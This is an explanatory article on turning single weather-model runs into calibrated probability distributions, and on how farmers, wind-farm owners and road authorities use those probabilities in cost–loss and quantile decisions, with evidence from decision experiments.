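# Calibrated weather-forecast distributions: turning a single model run into probabilities for decisions

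## What is a forecast distribution, and why does one model run not supply it?

A forecast distribution assigns probabilities to the values a weather quantity could take, such as tomorrow's lowest temperature at an airport or total rainfall over a river basin by Friday. A single run of a weather model produces only one value for each place and hour. Meteorologists call this value a deterministic forecast, and it comes with no estimate of how far off it might be.

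Statistical postprocessing uses the errors of past forecasts to correct new ones and attach probabilities to them. The first methods date from the late 1950s. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) review the field in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* and argue that every operational forecasting system should include postprocessing, because it still improves the output of even the most sophisticated models.

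### How a model run arrives at one number

A weather model computes how the atmosphere changes from a starting state, which forecasting centres build from observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that runs a global model for its member states, receives around 800 million observations a day and feeds about 60 million into its model after quality control, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Most of the observations come from about 90 satellite instruments, which detect radiation. The centre has to infer temperature and humidity from that radiation.

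Even 60 million observations leave gaps, which centres fill by data assimilation. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes this as a repeating cycle in which the centre takes a short forecast from the previous cycle (the background), compares it with new observations, and adjusts the model state to reflect them. The next forecast starts from this adjusted state, called the analysis, which is therefore partly a forecast itself.

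From there the model moves forward in small time steps. At each step it solves the equations of motion on a grid and uses simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. Canada's global deterministic model has had grid points about 15 km apart since July 2019. *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni, 2024) takes that model's temperature forecast for a weather station from the nearest grid point. A single run therefore gives one temperature for each station and lead time, which is the interval between the start of a forecast and the hour it is for.

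Machine learning has changed how forecasts are computed more than what a single run produces. ECMWF has run a machine-learning model operationally alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and a single run of the newer model also yields a single value.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The analysis is always somewhat wrong because instruments have errors, coverage is uneven, and inferring the state of the atmosphere from the measurements is inexact. These small errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. Recht (2026), in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, gives a simple example that anyone can try on a calculator: take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 3.9 × x × (1 − x), and repeat. After eleven steps, a sequence started from 0.200 is at 0.34, and one started from 0.201 is at 0.72. The rule has no randomness, so all of the uncertainty about step eleven comes from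 not knowing the third decimal place of the starting number.

The model adds errors of its own. It represents small-scale processes crudely or leaves them out, its numerical scheme is approximate, and its boundary conditions are imperfect. ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction* adds that even with perfect equations and a perfect starting state, the limited number of digits in a computer would still cause problems in a chaotic system. Values on a model grid also don't match the temperature at a particular thermometer. A station at the bottom of a valley may be colder than its surroundings on every clear night, and a model with points 15 km apart will miss this every time.

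That last kind of error is systematic, so it shows up in a record of past forecasts. Other errors change sign and size from day to day. Neither kind can be estimated from the run alone. A run can give the same 2°C in a settled spell, when the model is rarely wrong by much, and on a night when a small shift in the wind would bring in different air. ECMWF calls deterministic forecasts "probability forecasts in disguise" because they always have an error bar, even if only an average one. But working out that error bar requires information from outside the run, either the model's past errors or more runs.

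### What can be read off a CDF

The standard way to write a forecast distribution is as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the outcome Y is less than or equal to each value y. The CDF rises from near 0 at implausibly low values to near 1 at implausibly high ones.

A CDF can be built from past observations alone, without a forecast. Tippett (2010), in *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, a set of lectures on seasonal prediction, builds one from thirty summers in Trieste, whose June–August temperatures had a mean of 23.7°C and a standard deviation of 1.1°C. A normal (bell-shaped) curve with that mean and standard deviation gives an 88% probability that a summer stays below 25°C and a 33% probability that it stays below 23.2°C. This curve describes the climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes for a place and season. A forecast shifts and narrows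 that distribution. In Tippett's illustration, a warm forecast lowers the probability of a summer below 23.2°C from 33% to 18% if its skill is modest, and to 2% if its skill is high.

What the forecaster wants, then, is the distribution of outcomes given the model's number. Call that number X. The conditional distribution is

F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x),

which means: among the occasions on which the model gives x, the share on which the observed value turns out to be y or less. If the model's number carried no information about the weather, F(y | x) would be the same for every x and would equal the climatology.

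Suppose a model forecasts a minimum temperature of 2°C for tomorrow at some station. At this lead time, its past forecasts there have been 1°C too warm on average, with roughly normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2°C. F(y | 2) is then a normal distribution with a mean of 1°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Everything in the table is calculated from this distribution.

| Question | Where to look on the CDF | Answer |
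|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to reach 0°C or lower? | F(0 \| 2) | 31% |
| How likely is it to stay above 4°C? | 1 − F(4 \| 2) | 7% |
| What range should hold the outcome nine times in ten? | The values where F is 0.05 and 0.95 | −2.3°C to 4.3°C |
| What is a sensible single value? | The value where F is 0.5 | 1°C |

The last two rows use the CDF in reverse, starting with a probability and finding the corresponding value, called a quantile. The 0.95 quantile is the temperature that the outcome stays at or below with probability 0.95, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. The model's 2°C is the 0.69 quantile here, so the temperature falls to 2°C or below on about seven such nights in ten, which can't be determined from the 2°C alone.

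The 31% describes the class of nights on which this model forecasts 2°C for this station. A different class would have a different percentage. If the forecaster also takes the model's wind and humidity into account, two nights with the same 2°C can get different distributions. The probabilities based on temperature alone and those that also use wind and humidity can both be right, each for the class of nights it describes. Landry and colleagues condition on 18 predictors from the model and 7 others, such as the station's elevation and the day of the year.

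### The archive of forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have to estimate F from an archive of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each made up of a past model value and the observation that followed. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) use only such pairs in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*. In their main weather example, the model values are ECMWF's three-day forecasts of upper-air temperature at a point over Poland, issued twice a day from 2010 through 2016, which gives 5,114 pairs.

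Few other fields of prediction accumulate pairs of forecasts and outcomes so quickly. Walz and colleagues use the term "weather-like" for tasks that recur often and whose outcomes are soon known. The outcome of a three-day forecast is known after three days, and the next forecast follows twelve hours after the first. A seasonal forecast made once a year, such as the one for Trieste summers, yields only thirty pairs in thirty years.

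Even so, sorting the archive quickly leaves few past errors in each group. As a baseline, Landry and colleagues used the method from the invented example above. They subtracted the average past error from the forecast, then put a normal distribution around the result with the standard deviation of past errors. They calculated both figures separately for each of 1,066 North American stations, each starting hour, each lead time and each month. They had two years of forecasts and trained on the first 25 days of every month, so each average uses at most fifty errors.

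Sorting by the exact value of x would be worse, since the model may have given 2.0°C for that station only a handful of times. Every method therefore uses neighbouring cases, which requires an assumption, such as a bell-shaped distribution or a straight-line relation between forecast and outcome. Walz and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a higher model value goes with a higher chance of the outcome exceeding any given threshold.

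The observation y in each pair also needs checking, because sensors age and fail, as ECMWF's *Behind every forecast* (2026) describes. The observations used to start one forecast also help forecasters verify earlier ones. Landry and colleagues discarded 250 readings more than 15 degrees from the corrected one-day forecast because they suspected instrument faults.

### Ensembles, and why their raw output needs correction

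Instead of studying past errors, forecasters can run the model many times. An ensemble is a set of runs, called members, with slightly different starting states and often small changes to the model as well. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members, one started from the best available analysis and 50 from perturbed versions of it. The spread among the members indicates how uncertain the situation is on a given day. The obvious way to get a probability is to count members, so rain in 40 out of 50 gives an 80% chance of rain.

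Recht asks whether that figure is a valid probability and answers "Not really". All the members generally share one model, so if the model is too warm, they are all too warm, and changing their starting states doesn't correct the error. Tippett shows this with seasonal forecasts for a region around India. Counting members gave probabilities of 100%, 93% and 87% that the summer would average more than 26.3°C, but the observed temperature was almost always lower than every member's forecast.

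Raw ensembles also tend to be too narrow. The perturbations represent some sources of error but miss others, such as local effects at a site that the model grid doesn't resolve, so observations scatter more widely than the ensemble members. *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (Mylne, 2025) still lists insufficient spread as a problem for the fine-scale ensembles of the Met Office, the UK's weather service. This is only a tendency, and in May 2026 ECMWF changed its ensemble to reduce the spread of near-surface wind. Centres also perturb their models in different ways, so their ensembles have different faults. This is one reason for the shared archive described in ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026), which holds two decades of ensemble forecasts from 13 global centres.

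### Two meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses "calibration" for both a property of forecasts and a process that improves them. Walz and colleagues call forecasts calibrated when their probabilities match how often events occur, so that it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% chance of rain. This property is also called reliability. Vannitsem and colleagues use "statistical calibration" to mean a process that a weather service applies to its forecasts to make them more reliable.

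A service can put its forecasts through the calibration procedure and still not produce calibrated forecasts, for instance because the model has changed since the archive was made. Forecasts can also be calibrated without the procedure. US forecasters originally set their rain probabilities by judgement, and Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, describes the operational forecasts as excellently calibrated over many years. Using "calibration" only for the property and "postprocessing" for the procedure is clearer. Anyone who quotes the climatological chance of rain every day will be roughly calibrated, so judging a forecast takes other measures as well.

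### From odds to routine distributions

Weather forecasts included probabilities before weather models existed. Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, found odds and probabilities in forecasts made more than two centuries ago, although historians had traced the practice to W. E. Cooke's work in 1906. Wilks describes Cleve Hallenbeck's 1920 forecasts, which attached a numerical probability to a clearly defined event, as perhaps the first recognisably modern probability forecasts.

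Some of the earliest computer forecasts were run on the ENIAC in 1950, and for decades afterwards progress meant improving the single run rather than producing probabilities. Public forecasts, meanwhile, described uncertainty in words. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, reported from the US Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office that some forecasters wrote "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. In 1965 the Bureau made numerical rain probabilities official nationwide, defined as the probability of at least 0.01 inch at a given point during the forecast period. Forecasters estimated these probabilities by judgement. Statistical methods for deriving forecasts from model output, above all the regression technique called model output statistics, became established in the following decade.

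In a 1969 paper, Edward Epstein described the ensemble method: draw starting states at random according to their probability, run the model from each, and average the results. Epstein used it only to check a different method, so Wilks was surprised to find it there when rereading the paper much later. Operational use required bigger computers, and ECMWF's medium-range ensemble began in 1992.

Researchers lost some interest in getting probabilities from a single run once ensembles existed, but Landry and colleagues describe a recent revival. Many centres still produce deterministic forecasts, ensembles require a lot of computing power, and the same statistical methods work on the output of machine-learning models. The largest centres, however, are phasing out the standalone run. ECMWF added an ensemble version of its machine-learning model in July 2025. Its May 2026 upgrade removed the duplication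 between its high-resolution single forecast and the ensemble's control run, and the single forecast is now called the control run. The UK's public web and app forecasts already use probabilistic data, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, though television forecasts usually still show a single projection.

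## What can a decision-maker do with a distribution that a single number does not allow?

A fruit grower who hears that tomorrow's minimum will be 2°C must decide tonight whether to light the orchard heaters. The forecast is above freezing, but it could be wrong by enough to kill the blossom. The decision depends on how likely frost is and on how the cost of heating compares with the value of the crop. The cost–loss model, which dates from the 1950s, is the standard way to weigh these factors.

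### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose that heating costs C and always saves the crop, and that frost without heating costs L. Let p be the probability of frost. A grower who heats pays C whatever the weather does. A grower who doesn't heat pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL over many such nights. Heating is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or

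p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is called the cost–loss ratio, and it is the only information about the grower's finances that the rule requires. If heating would save only part of the crop, the loss it avoids replaces L. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies this version to de-icing power lines. Crews go out when the probability of icing exceeds the cost of the trip divided by the avoidable loss.

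Suppose the model forecasts a minimum of 2°C on each of two nights. Its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero on both, but the standard deviation is 1°C on the first night, which is settled, and 3°C on the second. The probability of frost (a minimum below 0°C) is then 2.3% on the first night and 25.2% on the second. With C = 1,000 and L = 10,000, the cut-off is 10%, so the grower should leave the heaters off on the first night and light them on the second.

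| Strategy | Expected cost, settled night | Expected cost, unsettled night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when the probability of frost exceeds 10% | 228 | 1,000 | 614 |
| Always heat | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Read "2°C" as "no frost" and never heat | 228 | 2,525 | 1,376 |
| Know the outcome in advance | 23 | 252 | 138 |

A neighbour has the same crop but pays 4,000 a night for heating, so C/L is 0.4 and the neighbour should heat on neither night. On the second night, then, one grower should heat and the other shouldn't, even though both have the same forecast. A single frost warning for the whole valley would be wrong for one of them.

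Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, prove that users do at least as well on average with a calibrated forecast distribution as with any deterministic message made from it, such as "no frost". Given the distribution, a user can choose the action with the best expected result. The action they would have taken on hearing the message is one of the options, so its expected result can't be better. This is true of every forecast, so it is also true on average. Some users, however, gain nothing from having the distribution.

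Farmers in India who plant after the first monsoon rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. A 30% chance of such a false start may be too much for a family that lives off its harvest but acceptable to one with a salary from elsewhere. The forecaster doesn't know each family's circumstances, so can't say when each should plant. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly probability forecasts of the local start of the monsoon rains to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

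The rule describes what people should do to minimise their average costs. They don't follow it exactly, but according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), they come closer when they have probabilities.

### How much to supply

Other decisions are about quantity. The owner of a wind farm has to tell the market today how much electricity the farm will deliver in each hour of tomorrow. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, works through an example from Nord Pool, the Scandinavian electricity market. If the farm produces more than the owner offered, the surplus usually sells for less than the day-ahead price. If it produces less, the owner has to buy the missing energy, usually for more than that price. Here a is the loss on each megawatt-hour (MWh) of surplus, and b is the loss on each MWh of shortfall.

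Suppose the owner is thinking of offering q and considers raising the offer by a small amount. With probability F(q), production will turn out to be q or less, and the extra energy offered will add to the shortfall at a cost of b per MWh. With probability 1 − F(q), production will exceed q, and the higher offer will save a per MWh by reducing the surplus. Raising the offer pays as long as a(1 − F(q)) is greater than bF(q). The best offer q* is where the two are equal:

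F(q*) = a / (a + b).

The owner should therefore offer a particular quantile of the forecast distribution. Suppose the day-ahead price is €50, surplus energy sells for €40 and missing energy costs €80. Then a, the loss per surplus MWh, is €10, b, the loss per missing MWh, is €30, and the best offer is the 0.25 quantile. If the forecast distribution for the hour is normal with a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20 MWh, this quantile is 86.5 MWh. The expected loss from imbalances is then €254, compared with €319 for an offer of 100 MWh. On a day when the standard deviation is 40 MWh, the best offer drops to 73 MWh, although the mean is still 100 MWh.

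Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. The frost rule can take the same form. A grower whose C/L is 0.1 should heat when the 0.1 quantile of the minimum temperature is below freezing. That quantile is 0.7°C on the settled night and −1.8°C on the unsettled one.

The whole distribution is more useful to a user than one quantile because the right quantile changes with a and b, and market prices change from hour to hour. *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy* (2022) points out that the trader generally knows neither the true distribution of production nor the right quantile level when making the offer. With the whole distribution, the trader can at least update the level without asking for a new weather forecast.

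A decision-maker also can't simply add quantiles. Pinson's second example is a grid operator who has to keep reserve power ready in case demand exceeds supply. Demand forecasts, wind forecasts and power stations can all fail at once, so the operator needs the distribution of their combined error. Suppose the errors in demand and wind are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 300 and 400 megawatts (MW). Their combined standard deviation is 500 MW, and a reserve of about 1,160 MW would cover the shortfall 99 times in 100. Adding the separate 99% reserves would give about 1,630 MW, so the operator would pay for about 470 MW more than needed.

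### What does a point forecast report?

The offer of 86.5 MWh is also a single number, but a better one for this owner than 100. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for "the forecast" of a quantity is meaningless until one specifies which feature of the distribution is wanted, or how errors will be penalised. The best number is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, the median if it is the absolute error, and a quantile if each unit of error is penalised more in one direction than in the other, as in the wind example.

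The mean and median are the same for a symmetric distribution, such as the normal ones above, but for rain they can be very different. If there is a 60% chance of a dry day and a 40% chance of 10 mm, the median is 0 mm and the mean is 4 mm. A forecast could give either as "the" expected rainfall, even though there is no chance of exactly 4 mm.

Gneiting demonstrates the problem with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts the true mean. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. When the error is divided by the forecast, the optimist wins. A fourth forecaster,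 who knows what the statistician knows but reports the best number for each measure, always does at least as well as the other three. The statistician lost on the last two measures because the mean was the wrong feature of the distribution to report for them.

Meteorologists mostly judge point forecasts by squared error. Gneiting counted 63 articles in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error. This measure favours forecasts of the mean, which will often be the wrong number for a user who is harmed more by errors in one direction than the other.

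Floods are an extreme case, because water does no damage until it reaches a certain level and may then do a great deal. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, gives an example in which the expected water level would cause no damage, but the average damage over the whole forecast distribution is 6.59 million dollars. An official who looked only at the expected level would see no reason to issue a warning.

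### Potential economic value

To compare forecasts across users, meteorologists express the saving as a fraction of the most that any forecast could save. This is called potential economic value, or relative economic value:

V = (E_climatology − E_forecast) / (E_climatology − E_perfect).

Each E is an average expense. E_climatology is the expense for a user who knows only how often the event occurs, and so always protects or never protects, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense for a user who protects whenever the event will occur and at no other time. The appendix to *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning ensemble model, traces the cost–loss model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and the measure of value to Richardson and Wilks around 2000. Richardson's work on ECMWF's ensemble had already appeared in a 1998 memorandum, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF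 Ensemble Prediction System*.

If the two kinds of night are equally common, frost follows a 2°C forecast 13.8% of the time. Without a forecast, the first grower's cheaper strategy is to heat every night, which costs 1,000. The cost falls to 614 with the distributions and would fall to 138 with perfect foresight. V is therefore (1,000 − 614) / (1,000 − 138), or 0.45, which means the grower gets 45% of what perfect foresight would save. For the grower who reads 2°C as "no frost", V is −0.44. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* advises users to use climatology instead of a forecast whose value is below zero.

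V varies between users. In the example, it is positive only when C/L is between 2.3% and 25.2%. A user with a higher ratio never heats and a user with a lower one always does, so neither needs the forecast. For the neighbour with a ratio of 0.4, V is zero. V peaks at 0.48 when C/L equals the frequency of frost, 13.8%. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that the peak is always at the event's frequency, because a user with that ratio has the hardest time choosing between the two fixed strategies.

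For rare events, forecasts are most valuable to users whose protection is very cheap relative to the loss it prevents. In *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), ice forms in 0.88% of cases, so forecasts are most valuable to a road authority whose treatment costs less than a hundredth of the loss it prevents. An authority whose treatment costs a tenth of the loss would need a forecast probability of 10%, more than eleven times the usual frequency, before it acted.

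The value of a yes-or-no forecast depends on its hit rate (the share of events it warned of) and its false alarm rate (the share of non-events with a warning). *Predictability and economic value* gives a formula for this value that needs both rates, so no single score can measure how useful a forecast is to every user. A yes-or-no forecast has the same pair of rates for everyone, but probabilities let each user choose when to act. A user with cheap protection can act at 2%, accepting many false alarms to have few misses, while a user with expensive protection waits for 50%.

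Published values described as "potential" need some care, because the researchers often chose each user's probability cut-off after seeing the results. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates six-hour rain forecasts, tries every attainable cut-off for each cost–loss ratio and reports the highest value. A user who instead acts whenever the stated probability reaches the cost–loss ratio could do worse if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

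Climatology can also be too easy a baseline for a forecast to beat. For one region of India, Aitken and colleagues calculate from the historical record a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't started by 26 June, which a farmer can see, the chance is 42%. A forecast compared with the 9% would get credit for information farmers already had.

### When a distribution adds nothing

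If forecast errors at a station always have a standard deviation of 2°C, the probability of frost depends only on the model's number and falls as that number rises. It is 10% when the model gives 2.6°C and 40% when the model gives 0.5°C. A grower with a ratio of 0.1 who has learned to heat whenever the forecast is below 2.6°C therefore makes the same decisions as one who receives the full distribution.

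The same holds for Walz and colleagues' method, which makes the weaker assumption that higher model values never make high outcomes less likely. The frost probability it produces therefore never increases as the model's number rises, so every cost–loss user has some cut-off for the raw number that works just as well as the probability. This is because a distribution calculated from the model's number alone can't contain more information about tomorrow than the number does.

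The grower's saving of 762 a night has two parts. A grower who sees only "2°C" but has kept good records knows that frost follows 13.8% of such forecasts. Since this is above 10%, the grower heats on both nights and pays 1,000 a night, which is 376 less than the cost of treating the forecast as "no frost". The other 386 comes from knowing which night is the unsettled one, which requires information beyond the single number, such as the model's other output or an ensemble.

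A threefold difference in spread makes the second saving large. Walz and colleagues say that the spread of such distributions varies only mildly in typical practice. If so, more of the benefit would come from learning the cut-off. That benefit still matters, because a forecaster who publishes distributions does the work once for everybody. Without a distribution, each user has to collect past forecasts and outcomes, find a personal cut-off, and find it again whenever prices change or the weather service replaces its model.

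Some decisions don't depend on the spread. If the loss from acting on a value a is the squared error, the expected loss is (a − m)² plus the variance, where m is the mean. The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best action is a = m. A user with this kind of loss would act on 2°C on both nights. They could use the spread to work out how large a loss to expect, which could matter for buying insurance, but it wouldn't change the action.

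Market rules can have a similar effect. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) considers a market in which surpluses and shortfalls settle at the same price. Each MWh offered gains or loses the difference between the day-ahead price and the balancing price, regardless of wind speed. To maximise expected profit, the owner should offer either nothing or the farm's full capacity, depending on which price looks likely to be higher. The offer doesn't depend on the 0.25 quantile from the earlier example, and a better wind distribution wouldn't change it.

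A distribution can also do harm if it is wrong. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) says that when a distribution is miscalibrated, its value over a point forecast "can be questionable". Suppose the forecaster had given a standard deviation of 1°C on both nights. The grower would have trusted the 2.3% chance of frost, left the heaters off twice, and paid an average of 1,376. That is the same as the grower who read 2°C as "no frost" paid, and more than a grower who ignored forecasts and always heated would have paid.

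### Gains in energy and transport

ECMWF found that its ensemble was more valuable than its high-resolution single run at every cost–loss ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found a less one-sided result when it compared an AI ensemble with a deterministic AI forecast from a different model. One day ahead, for temperatures in the warmest tenth of the local record, the deterministic forecast has value for users with ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. For the coldest tenth, the ranges are 0.05 to 0.71 for the deterministic forecast and 0.01 to 0.89 for the ensemble. The ensemble's wider range at the low end matters because *GenCast* describes ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as more typical for severe weather. From day seven, though, the deterministic forecast keeps a little value for warm extremes at ratios above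 about 0.3, while the ensemble's value shifts to lower ratios.

These ranges don't isolate the benefit of having a distribution. The two forecasts come from different models, and the comparison treats the deterministic one as a yes or no, just as the grower reads 2°C as "no frost". A user with a well-chosen cut-off would benefit more from the deterministic forecast.

*The application of sub-seasonal to seasonal (S2S) predictions for hydropower forecasting* (2021) uses a simplified cost model of a plant that can hold water back and sell power when the price is high. Probabilistic inflow forecasts consistently earned more per unit of energy than deterministic forecasts or climatology, and their advantage grew with the gap between peak and off-peak prices. Deterministic forecasts did best when the gap was below £20 per MWh and sometimes did worse than climatology when it was wide. According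 to the study, operators probably already capture some of this gain through their own awareness of the situation.

For the power-line crews, *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* estimates an expected cost of $51,913 with its icing probabilities, $69,064 with climatological ones and $39,055 with perfect knowledge. The forecast therefore closes 57% of the gap between climatology and perfect knowledge. The calculation depends on assumed costs, including $50,000 to send out a ground crew, and doesn't include a comparison with a good point forecast.

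Assumed costs are a general weakness of this research. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for weather decisions with explicit cost functions and found none, so they made up plausible ones. They then compared ECMWF's ensemble with a machine-learning ensemble, assuming that users always choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar temperature scores on a standard measure of accuracy. The machine-learning ensemble led to costs up to 15% lower for growers of hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11% higher for growers of more sensitive crops. Which ensemble is better depends on the part of the distribution where the user's decision changes. For wind-power offers, where every part of the distribution matters, the two differed little.

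The cost–loss measure can also miss real savings. *Beyond skill scores* (2020) studied month-ahead energy decisions in France with a more realistic model of how the user acts. In winter, extended-range temperature forecasts delivered more than 60% of the savings that a perfect forecast would bring. For the same application, the potential economic value of extended-range forecasts was zero.

Average profit can also miss part of the benefit. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) uses price forecasts to test strategies for charging a battery when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, a decision with the same form as those based on weather forecasts. In one setting, strategies based on distributions had no clear advantage over those based on point forecasts. In another, the distribution-based strategies traded on fewer days, about 80–87% of days in Germany and 55–63% in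 Spain, and substantially reduced the risk of large losses. Aitken and colleagues prove that a good forecast can lower a cautious user's expected profit while leaving that user better off. For example, a farmer warned of a likely dry spell may be better off buying drought-tolerant seed, even though it yields less in an average year.

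## Do people decide better when they are shown probabilities?

In experiments, people who see a probability or a margin of error usually make better decisions than people who see only a single forecast value. But few work out the cost–loss cut-off, and many fail to act on a low probability even when acting would save them money on average. Most of the evidence comes from games with small prizes and invented forecasts.

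### Salting roads in the laboratory

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) asked 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to run an imaginary road company. On each of 30 nights, the students saw a forecast of the minimum temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty ranging from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays. The chance of freezing above which salting saved tokens on average therefore ranged from 50% on Saturdays to 10% on Wednesdays. Each student played three of these games, and the researchers paid them a dollar for every thousand tokens left from one game, picked at random.

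Seventeen of the students saw only the forecast temperature, and the researchers told them that its error would vary from day to day but average about 2°F (1.1°C). Another 19 also saw that night's standard error, and the remaining 15 saw the temperature, the standard error and the probability of freezing. To remove luck from the comparison, Roulston and colleagues calculated what each decision would earn on average, given the true probability of freezing. This expected profit was 14,180 tokens per game for the first group, 15,590 for the second and 15,840 for the third. The groups with more information also took less risk, measured by the variance of their profits. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant.

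Since the first group knew the average error, the gain came from knowing which nights were more uncertain than others. In the orchard example, a grower with good records still couldn't get this part of the saving from the model's number. On only 11 of the 90 nights would a student who followed the cost–loss rule have made a different decision from one who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing. The better decisions hardly showed in the profits students actually made over all 90 nights, which were 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens in the three groups.

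Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used a longer version of the game in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes it in full. In the first experiment, 304 psychology students at the University of Washington decided whether to salt on each of 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and the penalty for not salting before a freeze was $6,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students earned one real dollar for every $1,000 they kept beyond what salting every night would have left them.

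One group saw only the temperature. A second also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw that probability as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth saw the temperature and a computer's recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17% cut-off. For half of the nights, LeClerc doubled the size of the forecast errors. The table gives results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

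| Shown with the temperature | Expected cost above the best possible, per night | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) | Didn't salt when the chance of freezing was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% |
| Probability | $223 | 2.58 | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 54% |

Students shown a probability or a frequency made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, even though those shown a probability were the most likely to skip salting when the risk was just above the cut-off. That mistake costs little on average, because a 20% chance of a $6,000 penalty is an expected loss of $1,200, only $200 more than the cost of salt. Overall, students shown a probability or a frequency were better at telling risky nights from safe ones. They salted on 77% of the nights above the cut-off and 16% of those below it, compared with 70% and 26% for students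 shown the temperature alone or with advice.

The other 134 students whose results LeClerc analysed received the less accurate forecasts first, and for them the benefit disappeared. When the forecasts improved, these students still trusted them less than the first set of students had trusted the same forecasts, and the four groups made decisions of about the same quality. LeClerc concludes that the students did not regain the trust they had lost.

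### A flood game at a conference

Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, ran a 15-minute game during a 2012 conference session on ensemble forecasting and collected complete answers from 98 players. The players controlled a gate that could protect a town by flooding farmland. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to the farmers. Leaving it shut cost 7,000 if the river rose above 3.9 m, so opening it had the lower expected cost when the chance of a flood was above 29%. Players first saw six forecasts, each with an expected water level, a margin of error and a probability of flooding. They then saw the same six in a different order, four with only the expected level and two with the margin of error as well.

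When players saw a forecast of 3.81 m with a margin of 0.07 m and a 10% probability of flooding, 6% of them opened the gate. When they saw only "3.81 m", 83% did, and most of them paid for protection that wasn't worth its cost. The full information had the opposite effect for a forecast of 3.52 m with a margin of 0.51 m and a 24% chance of flooding. With it, 45% opened the gate, compared with 10% without it. Players did better with the single number in this case, because 24% is below the cut-off.

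Players finished the second game with an average of 3,000 fewer tokens than the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. This difference probably overstates the benefit of the extra information. Everyone played the game with probabilities first, and the second game opened with a flood, which may have made players more cautious. Ramos and colleagues also judged decisions by their outcomes. For example, they counted leaving the gate shut at a 20% chance of flooding as a mistake because a flood followed. Judging the first five cases by the stated probabilities instead gives a saving of about 1,300 tokens per player, roughly half the actual difference in losses on those cases.

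### How broad is the evidence?

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, began a "living" systematic review, which they update as new studies appear. They identified 327 studies and report that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding in nearly all of those that compared forecasts with and without them. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and generally make better decisions with them.

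The evidence that people decide better with probabilities is narrower than *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023) suggests. That review for the Met Office treats the question as settled and cites the consistency of the result "across a huge number of papers". Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies, but only 29 came from a search limited to weather and climate. The others came from earlier reviews and from citations, which also led to fields such as health. They cite 15 studies for the claim that probabilities beat single values, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight of those. Ripberger and colleagues also say that the participants in experiments on numerical formats rarely represent the US public.

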